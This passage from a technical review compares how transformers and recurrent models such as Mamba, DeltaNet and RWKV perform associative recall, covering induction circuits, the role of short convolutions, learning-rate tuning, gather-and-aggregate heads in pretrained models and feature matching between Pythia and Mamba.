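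The key was corrupted as before, and the convolution's output was restored at a single position, with results averaged over 64 inputs. Restoring it at the value's position worked in one of the ten trained models, in the second layer of a model with width 32. In the other nine, the first layer's output at the next key contained the key's information.

Nothing in the task links C to F, but in A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1, the convolution at F mixes the four tokens 2, C, 3 and F. The vector at F can therefore contain both C and 3, and the state can store 3 under C there, one token later than expected. The delay does no harm, because even the last pair is followed by a token, the divider that comes before the query.

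At F, the two-token convolution in the circuit of Koren and colleagues would cover only 3 and F, so the circuit has to bind C to 3 at the value's position instead. The models of Arora and colleagues with two-token convolutions also learned the task, so they must have done the binding somewhere other than the next key, at least if they did it within one layer. The position therefore seems to depend on the length of the filter and on what training happened to find. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found something similar in a pretrained 370-million-parameter Mamba, where a convolution in layer 39 shifts names one position forward for reasons they couldn't determine.

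### Two meanings of induction

After these experiments, the group concluded that Mamba "does implement induction" after all. They reasoned that the convolution associates the key with its value and the state-space part then retrieves the value, which makes two stages, as in a transformer. Both stages happen inside one layer, so an intervention between layers reveals only the finished result.

This conclusion concerns the same trained models as the table above but uses a broader definition of induction. In the table, induction meant that an earlier layer had stored the key at the value's position, and Mamba failed that test. The broader definition requires only that the model bind the key to the value first and look up the value afterward, wherever the binding is stored and whichever component does the binding.

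The broader definition has precedent. Olsson and colleagues modified one-layer transformers to blend neighbouring keys. Unlike normal one-layer transformers, these models went through the same abrupt change during training as ordinary two-layer transformers. The idea therefore never depended on the number of layers.

But the broader definition is also easier to satisfy. With random pairs, a model has to connect each key to its value somehow, and almost the only procedure the definition excludes is finding the matching key first and then stepping to its neighbour. If Mamba counts as doing induction because its convolution binds pairs, DeltaNet and Hyena might count too. The group looked inside only Mamba's layers, so this study can't show whether they do.

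By the narrower definition, Mamba does direct retrieval. The definition is still useful because it correctly predicts which models need a second layer. It also helps researchers decide where to look, because a method that only inspects the vectors between layers will find information about the key at the value's position in a transformer but miss the binding in Mamba entirely.

The two kinds of model also learn differently. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the training loss of one-layer recurrent models mostly falls smoothly, with no clear sign of induction heads forming. One-layer transformers showed a sudden drop in loss like the one associated with induction heads but still failed the task, so a sudden drop is poor evidence of which procedure a model has learned.

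The difference between attention and Mamba on this task is therefore smaller than it first appeared. Both bind keys to values before the query arrives. Attention and Based use two layers to do this, while Mamba uses one, in which its convolution does the job of a transformer's previous-token head.

### Keys and values that are not neighbours

A convolution spanning four tokens can bind a key to a value only if they are close together, which they always are in the standard task. To see what happens when they are not, the group designed Associative Treecall (ATR). It generates each document from a probabilistic grammar, a set of random rules for expanding phrases into smaller phrases and tokens. The last token of each phrase is its head, which is the parent of the phrase's other members. The query is a token from the document, and the answer is its parent.

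For example, suppose a phrase consists of p, then a smaller phrase "q s", then r:

p q s r

The parent of q is s, the head of the small phrase. The parent of p is r, three places later, and r is also the parent of s. A model can't solve this by always taking the next token. In natural language, too, the main word of a phrase can be several words away from the words that depend on it.

The grammar has 40 kinds of phrase and 20 different tokens. Its rules expand to at most five items, and phrases nest up to ten deep. A variant of the task asked for a token's last sibling instead of its parent, but nearly all the models scored above 80% on it at every width, so it couldn't distinguish between them.

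On parent queries, the architectures used the same procedures as before. Attention and Based stored the association at the value's position and looked it up in the second layer, while Mamba still did direct retrieval. Unexpectedly, Mamba could learn ATR without its convolution, which it had failed to do on the standard task. These models recovered under interventions at the value's position. With no convolution to do the binding, the first layer used its state to move the key's information to the value, and the second layer retrieved it, the same two-layer procedure that attention learned.

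This result matters for the dispute over what a recurrent state can do. It shows that the state-space part of Mamba can bind a key to a value at a distance, so the convolution is not the only route. In ordinary Mamba, training seems to use the convolution, which is easier. The result doesn't explain why the same models failed on the standard task without a convolution. Keys and values were always adjacent in that task, but its vocabulary was also about 400 times larger, and either difference could matter. With only 20 tokens, it is much easier to keep their codes apart.

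A model can also partly solve ATR without recall. All documents come from the same grammar, so the model can learn which parents are likely for a given token. That probably explains why a one-layer attention model of width 256, which fails the standard task, still answered 74.69% of ATR queries correctly, compared with 96.25% for a two-layer model.

To test for memorisation, the group withheld 20% of the possible query-answer combinations from training. Attention at width 256 scored 95.62% on the combinations seen in training and 68.12% on the withheld ones. Mamba also had a large gap, but it did better overall than the other alternatives to attention. H3 did poorly on the seen combinations but beat Mamba on the withheld ones at three of the five widths. BaseConv used induction much less on withheld combinations than on seen ones, while the other designs used the same procedure for both.

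Attention and Mamba generalised better than most of the other architectures although their procedures differ, and the researchers conclude that induction is no more general than direct retrieval. These results don't support their initial idea that binding at the value is the robust way to do recall and that a good architecture should learn it.

### Limits of the evidence

These results all come from models with at most three layers and 256 dimensions, trained only on artificial data. A layer in such a model can specialise completely in recall. In a language model, the same weights must also predict text, so the work of recall might be divided differently. Bick, Xing and Gu, whose study Koren and colleagues describe as the closest to their own, explain retrieval in pretrained recurrent models through a gather-and-aggregate mechanism. This mechanism splits the work between two stages and doesn't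 fit the single-layer account well.

The task has only one query, always after exactly 32 pairs. With several queries scattered through the sequence, a model would have to keep the pairs intact while answering. Okpekpe and Orvieto chose the multi-query version because earlier work had found that it better separates attention from recurrent models. The interventions don't show whether DeltaNet or Mamba would still finish the lookup in the first layer with several queries.

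*From Approximation to Emergence* lists several ways such interventions can mislead. The restored vector may not fit the corrupted sequence around it, more than one circuit may do the same job, or the information may be spread over many vectors. The book recommends combining restoration with ablation and with tests on new data, and the group did both. Their results are nearly all-or-nothing, which leaves little room for a second circuit that depends on the key. The conclusions about where the binding is in Mamba and attention are therefore fairly secure for these models.

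The accuracy comparisons are less reliable. DeltaNet scored 85.3% at width 64, 55.5% at width 128 and 84.8% at width 256. Widening a model shouldn't reduce its accuracy that much, so the group probably didn't try a learning rate that suited DeltaNet at width 128. A search over about six values could easily miss the narrow range of suitable learning rates that Okpekpe and Orvieto found for recurrent models.

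The claim that Mamba needs its convolution has the same problem, since a model that fails at six learning rates might succeed at a seventh. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) therefore describes the convolution's role as contested.

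## Which part of a recurrent block binds key to value

Two parts of a recurrent block could join a key to its value. The short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, and the state update can also record which token followed which. Or neither part may be essential, and the models that failed without one of them had an unsuitable learning rate. The experiments seem to conflict. Koren and colleagues and Aryaman Arora's group both found that Mamba failed at recall without its convolution, but Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the convolution from a one-layer Mamba and still got 98%.

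Without the convolution, a single layer has little information about which value followed which key. In plain linear attention, the state is a sum of one term per token, so token order doesn't affect it. The lists A 2 C 3 and A 3 C 2 leave the same state, which therefore doesn't record which digit followed C. A forget gate or a delta rule makes the state depend on order. If the decay depends on the current token, 3 shrinks the term C added by a different factor than 2 would. Under the delta rule, a later token erases more or less of C's term depending on how much their keys overlap. Some information about order therefore survives without a convolution, but in an awkward form that training may not learn to use.

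### One switch at a time

Comparisons between whole architectures can't separate these explanations, because a Mamba-2 block and a Gated DeltaNet block differ in several ways. Boesch and Wee built small one-layer models, which they call cells, and changed one component at a time. Every cell had a width of 32, a state of 1,024 entries and about 29,000 parameters. Each input was a table of 8, 16 or 32 key-value pairs followed by queried keys, and the cell had to fill in the value at a masked slot after each queried key. Values came from a set of 26 tokens, and guessing a random value from the table scored about 0.07.

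The convolution covered four tokens and added about 500 parameters. Boesch and Wee count it as adding no recurrent state, although a model generating text has to keep the last three inputs in a buffer of at most a few hundred numbers.

These are the average accuracies at 32 pairs, over at least ten random seeds:

| Cell | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule and decay) | 0.518 | 0.983 |
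| Mamba-2 (decay only) | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 (decay and a correction like the delta rule's) | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 with the correction switched off | 0.390 | 0.958 |

The convolution made the largest difference in every row. The cells in the last two rows have the same parameter count and differ only in the delta-rule term. That term added 0.26 without the convolution (0.32 in a rerun with further controls) and 0.034 with it. The two components seem to do partly the same job, and a cell that already mixes neighbouring tokens gains little from a better update. At 16 pairs, all the cells from these two families scored at least 0.9998 with the convolution.

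Boesch and Wee checked whether the cells were reading the table by shuffling which value went with which key and scoring the trained cells on the old answers. Accuracy dropped to about chance, as expected for a model that looks up pairs in context.

The factorial experiment also explains why earlier studies disagreed about the delta rule. In the rerun, a Mamba-2 with its usual convolution scored 0.849 and an RWKV-7 cell without a convolution scored 0.702, which makes the delta-rule design look worse. But within the RWKV-7 cell, the delta-rule term clearly helped.

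Two features of the setup probably inflate the convolution's effect. The model answers at the masked slot, not at the queried key as in standard MQAR, so the convolution also has to bring information about the preceding key into that slot. The cells are also very small, and at the larger width of 128 every cell solved every setting.

Decay made no measurable difference to the average score. Over 20 seeds, a delta-rule cell averaged 0.561 without decay and 0.518 with it, a gap well within chance variation (p = 0.86). The first three seeds had suggested that decay lowered the score by 0.32, and Boesch and Wee still repeat that figure in their closing discussion. The two cells differed mainly in the spread of their scores, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.93 without decay and from 0.30 to 0.80 with it.

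Boesch and Wee also checked whether the convolution harms state tracking, which recurrent models are supposed to be good at. The model read a series of permutations of five objects and had to give the running result, one of 120 possibilities. After four permutations, the Gated DeltaNet cell scored 0.524 with the convolution and 0.389 without it. The convolution helped at every length tested, although both versions scored below 0.09 after 16 permutations. They treat these results only as evidence about how easily small cells learn the task.

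### What the learning rate changes

Okpekpe and Orvieto did more than 3,000 training runs, with a much finer grid of learning rates than *Zoology* used. In their one-layer experiments, a tuned Mamba scored 99% on MQAR. It scored 98% without the convolution, 98% without the gate, and 98% with only the state-space layer followed by a small feed-forward network. Adding position encodings made almost no difference. They conclude that Mamba's ability to recall comes from the state-space layer itself.

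Their one-layer transformer, by contrast, scored 2% without a convolution and 99% with one before its queries, keys and values. Convolving the keys alone was enough, much as blending neighbouring keys helped the one-layer transformers of Olsson and colleagues. Convolving the values alone also worked, though the reason is less obvious, since the keys still contain no information about the previous token. The model may add up codes for whole pairs and pick out the right one afterwards, as in the S4D solution of Huang and colleagues. A convolution is therefore sufficient for binding in a layer that otherwise fails, but according to Okpekpe and Orvieto's results, Mamba doesn't need one.

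Tuning also mattered for copying. A 12-layer Mamba with a width of 1,024 and 80 million parameters copied nothing correctly. Doubling the number of layers, which brought the model to 150 million parameters, raised accuracy to 16%, while widening the 12-layer model to the same size raised it to 100%. A comparison that matches parameter counts by adding layers can therefore make Mamba look far worse at copying than it is.

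Boesch and Wee repeated the learning-rate check on their own cells, trying three rates without the convolution:

| Cell, 32 pairs | Shared learning rate | Best learning rate for each cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, no convolution | 0.518 | 0.870 |
| Gated DeltaNet, with convolution | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| Mamba-2, no convolution | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| RWKV-7, with convolution | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| RWKV-7 without its correction, with convolution | 0.958 | 0.997 |

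For the delta-rule cell, tuning cut the convolution's advantage from 0.47 to 0.13. The best of the three rates tested was the highest, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap further. Tuning nearly eliminated the delta-rule term's advantage in cells with a convolution.

The Mamba-2 cell without a convolution hardly improved, which conflicts with Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98%. Several differences could explain this. Okpekpe and Orvieto used model widths from 64 to 2,048, searched more learning rates, and had no masked slots in their task. Boesch and Wee also wrote their own version of Mamba-2, which learned less well than the official code. With the same state size, the official version scored 0.867 at the shared learning rate and 0.955 at its best one. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution reached 1.000 in the same session, so it kept a small advantage over a properly tuned Mamba-2.

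### Decay and unused state

Poor training can leave a state mostly empty. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, measured how much of its state a model uses. They start from the rank of a block of the unrolled weight matrix, which the state size limits, and replace it with a smoother count. If $p_m$ is the share of each of the block's singular values in their sum, the effective state size is

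$$\exp\Big(-\sum_m p_m \log p_m\Big)$$

Four equal singular values give 4. One that makes up 97% of the sum, with three others at 1% each, gives about 1.2.

Across many small models trained on MQAR, effective state size per pair tracked accuracy much more closely than nominal state size per pair. Some models failed because they had used up their state. Others failed because they never learned to use much of the state available, which Parnichkun and colleagues call state collapse. With 128 pairs, collapse affected linear attention with a forget gate and linear attention with fixed decay, but not plain linear attention, which never decays its state. The two decaying models did worse than plain linear attention when trained without a penalty pushing their decay factors towards 1, and better when trained with it.

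Boesch and Wee's finding that decay did not hurt performance may hold only for short tasks, because 32 pairs span few tokens over which decay can compound.

Parnichkun and colleagues also removed the convolution from Mamba. Two of its state-space layers, stacked, scored about zero on MQAR at every state size from 16 to 256 entries per channel. Gated linear attention, also without convolution, learned the task with the same state sizes and improved as its state grew.

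They traced Mamba's failure to the starting values of its decay. In each channel, state entry n starts with a decay rate of n. With a step size of 0.1, entry 1 keeps 90% of its content per token, entry 16 keeps 20% and entry 64 keeps 0.2%, so extra entries add almost no memory at the start of training. When the team gave gated linear attention the same decay rule, it failed too, and dividing the rates by a larger constant improved accuracy without adding state. They made this repair in the combined layer and not in Mamba itself, so it doesn't prove that Mamba would also recover, but it weakens the case that the missing convolution alone caused the failure. Boesch and Wee cite this paper as support for the convolution explanation, but it supports an explanation based on initialisation at least as well.

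Decay lets a model forget, a benefit that MQAR can't measure because the task gives a model nothing to forget. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four language models with a billion parameters each and measured their effective state size at the markers between documents. It dropped sharply with softmax attention, less with gated linear attention, slightly with fixed decay, and not at all with plain linear attention. The models' ability to predict repeated word pairs followed nearly the same order, although the first three predicted ordinary text about equally well. This is only a correlation across four models, but it is a reason not to remove decay just to improve a recall score.

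### Keys longer than one token

A four-token filter can't span a key of twelve tokens. At the first token of the value, it reaches back only over the last three tokens of the key, so two keys that end in the same three tokens look identical to it. Rochau built a recall task around this difficulty, with 32 pairs, keys and values of up to 12 tokens, and keys that deliberately overlap. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for models with 1.2 to 1.4 million parameters:

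| Model | One-token keys (standard MQAR) | Longer keys, medium | Longer keys, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 99.9 | 89.3 | 69.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 42.0 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.9 | 76.6 | 27.8 |
| Softmax attention | 100.0 | 22.2 | 1.1 |

Mamba-3 has no convolution. Its write includes the previous token only as that token's key multiplied by its own value, so it doesn't join a key to the value that follows. Its 99.9% on standard MQAR therefore means that it bound the pairs through the recurrence. On the hard version, with longer keys, it did worse than Mamba and Mamba-2, which both have a convolution filter. This is consistent with the view that local mixing helps but doesn't establish it, because Mamba and Mamba-2 differ by 28 points on the hard version despite having the same filter length, and Mamba-2's three seeds ranged from 30% to 66%.

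Attention's collapse is a reason to be cautious about the ranking. This small transformer scored 22.2% on the medium version with all three seeds, so it probably learned some easy part of the task and then stopped improving. An ordinary induction circuit matches only one previous token, which isn't enough when keys overlap.

Rochau's own designs did best on the longer keys, reaching 96.9% on the medium version and 82.6% on the hard one. Some of them write several independent values into each small state at once. In one such design, switching off the gates on writing and reading cut accuracy on the hard version from 82.0% to 60.3%, but in a variant that rotates its state, the same change lowered it by only 0.4 points. Rochau doesn't separate the causes, and writing several values at once did not lower the loss of language models with about 500 million parameters.

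### What newer update rules are for

Recent delta-rule designs keep the convolution but change the state update that follows it. *Muir* (2026) describes local mixing before the state update as standard practice and critical for recall. The update then has to keep thousands of stored pairs from interfering with each other.

Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule to remove single key-value pairs and the forget gate to decay the whole state. Kimi Delta Attention gives every key coordinate its own decay, so part of the state can persist while the rest fades. But in both designs, one number $\beta_t$ controls both how much the model erases and how much it writes, as *KDA+* also points out for Kimi Delta Attention.

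*Gated DeltaNet-2* separates the two. In the notation used above, with the channel-wise decay in a diagonal matrix $D_t$, its update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}D_t\,\big(I - (b_t\odot k_t)\,k_t^\top\big) + (w_t\odot v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The vector $b_t$ sets how much to erase along each key coordinate, and $w_t$ sets how much of each value coordinate to write. If there is no decay and each gate is uniform across coordinates, reading back a unit-length key gives $(1-b)$ times the old value plus $w$ times the new one. The plain delta rule uses $\beta_t$ for both $b$ and $w$. With separate gates, the model can erase a stale value without replacing it ($b=1$, $w=0$), or add a second value while keeping the first ($b=0$, $w=1$).

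NVIDIA researchers trained their Gated DeltaNet-2 and other recurrent models at 1.3 billion parameters with equal state sizes, then tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. One test hides several facts under different keys and asks for one of them. In 1,000 tokens of text, Gated DeltaNet-2 found the right fact 72.6% of the time, compared with 58.0% for Gated DeltaNet, 54.0% for Kimi Delta Attention and 29.0% for Mamba-2. At 4,000 tokens, the scores were 37.8%, 27.8%, 28.0% and 21.4%. On one single-fact test at 4,000 tokens, however, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 31.8% and Gated DeltaNet 60.6%.

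The developers also trained a version that kept the separate gates but dropped the delta correction, so it only added to the state. It scored 7.6 and 17.7 points lower on two single-fact tests and 6.9 points lower on the several-fact test, but only 0.8 points lower on average on a set of more realistic extraction and question-answering tasks. Averaging each gate into a single number showed that the erase gate mattered more than the write gate.

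All these models have a convolution, so the delta rule can help even when local mixing is already in place. Boesch and Wee's tuned cells gained almost nothing from it, but they were close to perfect accuracy and had at most 32 pairs to keep apart. Long text contains far more material that can overwrite a stored pair.

### Attributions that survive tuning

Mamba can recall without its convolution, but the convolution makes binding much easier to learn, especially in small models. Okpekpe and Orvieto's tuned models, Mamba-3's score on standard MQAR and the initialisation failure found by Parnichkun and colleagues are all evidence that Mamba does not need the convolution to recall. The delta-rule cell still gained from it after tuning, and a one-layer transformer succeeded only when it was added.

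Delta-rule models also do not recall better as a class than models with decay alone, since a tuned cell with the correction switched off reached 0.997. The correction has a narrower benefit, which is to protect against interference when a state has much to hold. DeltaNet may also have an advantage in training. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that it was the only recurrent design that tolerated as wide a range of learning rates as a transformer. They suspect that decay makes the other designs more sensitive to the learning rate, because repeatedly shrinking the state also shrinks the training signal from distant tokens.

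## What retrieval looks like inside pretrained language models

The small models in the intervention studies were trained only on recall. A pretrained language model has dozens of layers trained on ordinary text, and the weights used for retrieval are also used for grammar and facts. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) found that pretrained transformers and recurrent models both retrieve in two steps across two layers. This conflicts with the small-model result, where Mamba did the whole lookup in one layer.

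### Pruning Llama until retrieval fails

Bick and colleagues began with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Recurrent models match transformers on many tests of knowledge but do worse on MMLU unless they train for much longer. MMLU requires the model to output the letter of the correct answer. For example, one question about wireless networks offers (A) WPA, (B) Access Point, (C) WAP and (D) Access Port. A model that identifies "Access Point" as the answer still has to retrieve the letter B next to it. The other knowledge tests in the comparison, such as ARC and HellaSwag, score the probability the model assigns to each full answer, so the model doesn't have to retrieve a letter.

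Removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer transformer, starting with the last, steadily lowered its knowledge score. Its MMLU score hardly changed until the removal of one particular layer made it collapse. The smallest model that still worked kept the first 18 layers. It scored 66% on MMLU and 39% on the knowledge tests, compared with 68% and 69% for the full model.

They then removed layers from this pruned model one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. Only the last two, layers 16 and 17 (counting from 0), were critical for MMLU but made little difference to knowledge. Silencing heads one at a time narrowed this down to head 22 in layer 16 and head 24 in layer 17. With every other head in those two layers switched off, the pruned model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. It scored 24.4% without head 22 and 25.6% without head 24, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among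 four options. The knowledge score stayed at 39% throughout.

This drop overstates how much the full model depends on a single head, because in the pruned network no later layer and no other head in the last two layers can compensate. Bick and colleagues also tested the unpruned Llama on a dictionary task, in which the prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84" and the model must return one of the values. With 20 pairs, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without head 22 and to 62% without head 24. On MMLU, the full model's accuracy was 61.9% with ten retrieval heads silenced and 38.1% with twenty silenced.

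### The gather head and the aggregate head

The attention weights of the two heads suggest how they divide the work. In the layer 16 head, which Bick and colleagues call a gather head, the newline at the end of each answer option attends to that option's tokens, so its vector comes to contain both the letter and the answer text. In the layer 17 head, called the aggregate head, the last token of the prompt attends to the four newlines, puts most of its weight on the newline of the option that fits the question, and copies the letter from it. Earlier work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer, described similar heads for multiple-choice questions. The dictionary results indicate that the pair also performs other kinds of lookup.

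Gather-and-aggregate resembles the induction circuit, in which an earlier layer stores the key where a later layer can access it. But a gather head condenses a segment of any length, while a previous-token head binds one token to its neighbour. In the dictionary, the vector at the newline holds both "scallops" and "84". *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) explains this with a similar example.

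Other tasks rely on the same heads. Silencing 30 of them in the full Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.3% to 7.8%, while its knowledge score fell only from 68.5% to 64.4%. The effect also depends on the format of the question. On the ARC questions, silencing 30 heads lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 53.6% when the model had to give a free-form answer in a chat, but only from 54.9% to 47.9% when it just had to score the full answers.

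The prompt partly determines how concentrated retrieval looks. When the dictionary prompt ended without a space, which forced the model to continue in an unusual way, single heads showed clear effects with 20 to 30 pairs. With the more natural trailing space, similar effects appeared only with much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suspect that the extra space spreads retrieval over more heads.

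Bick and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B relies on heads 24 and 27 of layer 17, but their list of the 50 heads whose removal hurts that model most on the dictionary task includes none from layer 17. The list may belong to a smaller Llama, because every head on it has a number below 24, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer. If the team used this list to choose which heads to silence in Llama-3.1-8B, those experiments may understate how much the model depends on its retrieval heads.

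### The same analysis in Falcon-Mamba and Llamba

Once unrolled, a recurrent layer has weight matrices like attention's, one per head in Mamba-2 and one per channel in the original Mamba, so the same method works on it. Falcon-Mamba-7B has 8,192 channels per layer. Bick and colleagues pruned Falcon-Mamba and Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model, in the way they had pruned Llama, and found that two layers were critical in each. These are the MMLU scores of the pruned models, in percent, with only the selected heads or channels active in the last two layers:

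| Pruned model | Gather + aggregate heads kept | Both stages | No gather | No aggregate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In Bick and colleagues' results, only Llama falls to near chance when either stage is removed, though they describe all three models this way. The recurrent models kept between 38% and 53% of their above-chance accuracy. If the answer had to pass through the gather heads and then the aggregate heads, removing either set would have reduced accuracy to chance. Some of the information evidently takes another route, perhaps because earlier layers have already done part of the gathering.

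A second test restricted what the remaining heads could read. The gather heads could move information only within an answer option, to its final token, and the aggregate heads could read only those final tokens. Bick and colleagues report that accuracy didn't fall in any of the three models. This is their best evidence that recurrent models retrieve in two steps, because under these restrictions the last two layers could pass the letter to the end of the prompt only through a summary token. The test shows that this route is sufficient, but not that the unrestricted models always use it.

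Llama's heads had sharp weights that stopped at the edges of a segment. In the recurrent models, the gather heads also gave weight to tokens beyond those edges, and the aggregate heads gave weight to both the right token and its neighbours. The recurrent models also needed more aggregate heads. The pruned Llama reached 98% of its full MMLU score with one, while Llamba needed two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%.

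Of the two recurrent models, Falcon-Mamba is the better test of whether different architectures converge on the same mechanism. Llamba's developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B, training it to imitate that model layer by layer. Its gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same as its teacher's, which is what imitation would produce. Falcon-Mamba wasn't trained to copy Llama, and its two critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64. So the evidence that a recurrent model develops gather and aggregate heads without a transformer teacher comes only from Falcon-Mamba.

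Bick and colleagues also silenced retrieval heads in the full Llamba-8B. Silencing 30 heads lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%, and they conclude that the model spreads retrieval over many weak heads. Other scores from the same experiment fit this less well. Llamba-3B lost 19% of its MMLU score after ten heads, more than either Llama model lost. Llamba-8B's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose by 82%. On extracting facts from web pages, Llamba-8B scored 20% before any heads were silenced, compared with 91% for Llama-3.1-8B, so it had little retrieval ability to lose.

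### Attention in the aggregate position

If the aggregate step is the weak point, a model with both kinds of layer should use attention for that step. Zamba-2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues chose nine of its attention heads that mattered for MMLU and blocked them from passing information to the last token of the prompt, but let them keep moving it between earlier tokens. They left the recurrent layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70%. Hybrid models can also divide the work differently. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that linear-attention layers help determine what the softmax layers retrieve.

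The team then did the reverse, adding attention to a recurrent model. They trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one and combined them without further training. The resulting model scored 64% on knowledge against Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU against Llama's 67%. Next they swapped in one original Llama layer at a time. Most swaps made little difference to the MMLU score or lowered it, but restoring layer 17 raised it to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 brought it to 50%.

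One attention head therefore recovered about a third of the gap, but in a model that had not finished training. The released Llamba-8B, which has the same architecture and went through whole-model training, scores 60.7% with no attention layers. Whole-model training thus recovers more than the swap did, and the 33% starting point shows how badly Mamba-2 layers imitate an aggregate head when trained in isolation, not the most that such layers can do.

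Bick and colleagues attribute the weak aggregate step to the fixed-size state. But lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, because a 7-billion-parameter model's state could store far more information than a question with four short options contains. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts that put the query first, where Mamba can still fail to pick out the relevant information even though the query has already identified what to keep. By contrast, Jelassi and colleagues had found that a small Mamba trained directly on such a task generalised perfectly when the query came first. Training may explain the difference, because ordinary text seldom rewards that skill as directly.

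### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied convergence more broadly, asking whether a transformer and a Mamba model represent the same things, regardless of how they retrieve them. They compared the 12-layer Pythia-160M with the 24-layer Mamba-130M, both trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

Single neurons are hard to compare because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Wang and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every layer. This network rewrites a layer's vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a dictionary of 24,576. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons. For example, one might be active on the word "in" before a place name, and another on the phrase "more or less".

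For each Pythia feature, they recorded its activity on a million tokens and looked for the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average of these best correlations was 0.681. Two comparisons help to interpret this number:

| What the Pythia features are matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.681 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
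| A second set of features from the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Random features with the same sparsity | below about 0.2 |

So changing the architecture lowered the average match by only 0.044 more than changing the random seed did. For more than 60% of the features, the match with Mamba was within 0.05 of the match with the second Pythia. Matched features also tended to be at the same relative depth, with a feature from layer 4 of Pythia usually matching one near layer 8 of Mamba. The gap stayed small in models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the match was 0.792 for Mamba and 0.847 for a second Pythia. With RWKV, another recurrent design, the average fell to 0.61.

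The simplest features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, matched best. Abstract features correlated less, even between two Pythia models. A weak match can therefore mean that the two models differ, or only that the feature is complicated, and Wang and colleagues say they couldn't identify any feature specific to one architecture. The comparison also provides little evidence about recall, because two models that read the same text will both represent the word "in", however they look things up. Wang and colleagues had to trace a circuit to study recall.

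### An induction circuit that writes one token late

One study tested Mamba-130M on random sequences in which a token A precedes a token B, and A appears again between 8 and 128 tokens later. The model should then predict B. The study used path patching, an interchange intervention that lets the replaced activation affect the output only along chosen routes.

They first replaced each layer's recurrent state, just before the second A, with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. In layer 17, this lowered the model's score for B by 8 to 10 units. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 8 cuts the odds of B about 3,000-fold. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.

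They found that B enters layer 17's state one token after B's own position. Replacing the input to the state at that later token lowered the score by 9 to 17, while replacing it at B's position changed nothing. They then replaced the inputs to the layer's short convolution. Corrupting either A or B at its own position lowered the score by about 8 to 15. So the convolution, as it passes over the token after B, picks up both A and B and writes them into the state together. When A appears again, the layer reads B out.

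Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Both first join neighbouring tokens and later look up the result. A transformer does this with two heads in two layers, while Mamba-130M does both steps in layer 17.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found the same delay a year earlier, in the first study to look for circuits in Mamba. They tested indirect object identification, in which a model reads something like "When Ann, Ben and Cara arrived at the park, Cara and Ann gave a ball to" and should continue with "Ben". The 48-layer Mamba-370M got about 96% of these right.

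One experiment tested which layers had to carry information between tokens. It gave every layer's convolution corrupted input, then restored layers one by one, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 39 takes in each name one token late, through the convolution, and sends the information almost entirely to the last token of the prompt. In a reduced version of the circuit, blocking its output at all other tokens lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

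Layer 39 also stores names in a simple form. The researchers averaged its input over many sentences containing, for example, "John", then subtracted that average and added the one for another name. The model switched to the other name more than 95% of the time. An average taken at one of the three name positions in the first clause worked at the other two, but it transferred poorly to names repeated in the second clause. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as a repeat. The researchers found only a partial circuit, and didn't work out what happens before layer 39 or how the later layers decode its output.

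The off-by-one write appears in two pretrained Mamba models and in nearly all of the small ones that Arora and colleagues trained, where the convolution moved the key's information to the next key. No one has explained the delay, and there is no obvious reason for it, since the convolution at B's own position also covers both A and B. The toy mechanism does seem to carry over to pretrained models, at least on toy-like input, where a pretrained Mamba binds and retrieves within a single layer, as the small ones did.

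### Serial recall and ablated channels

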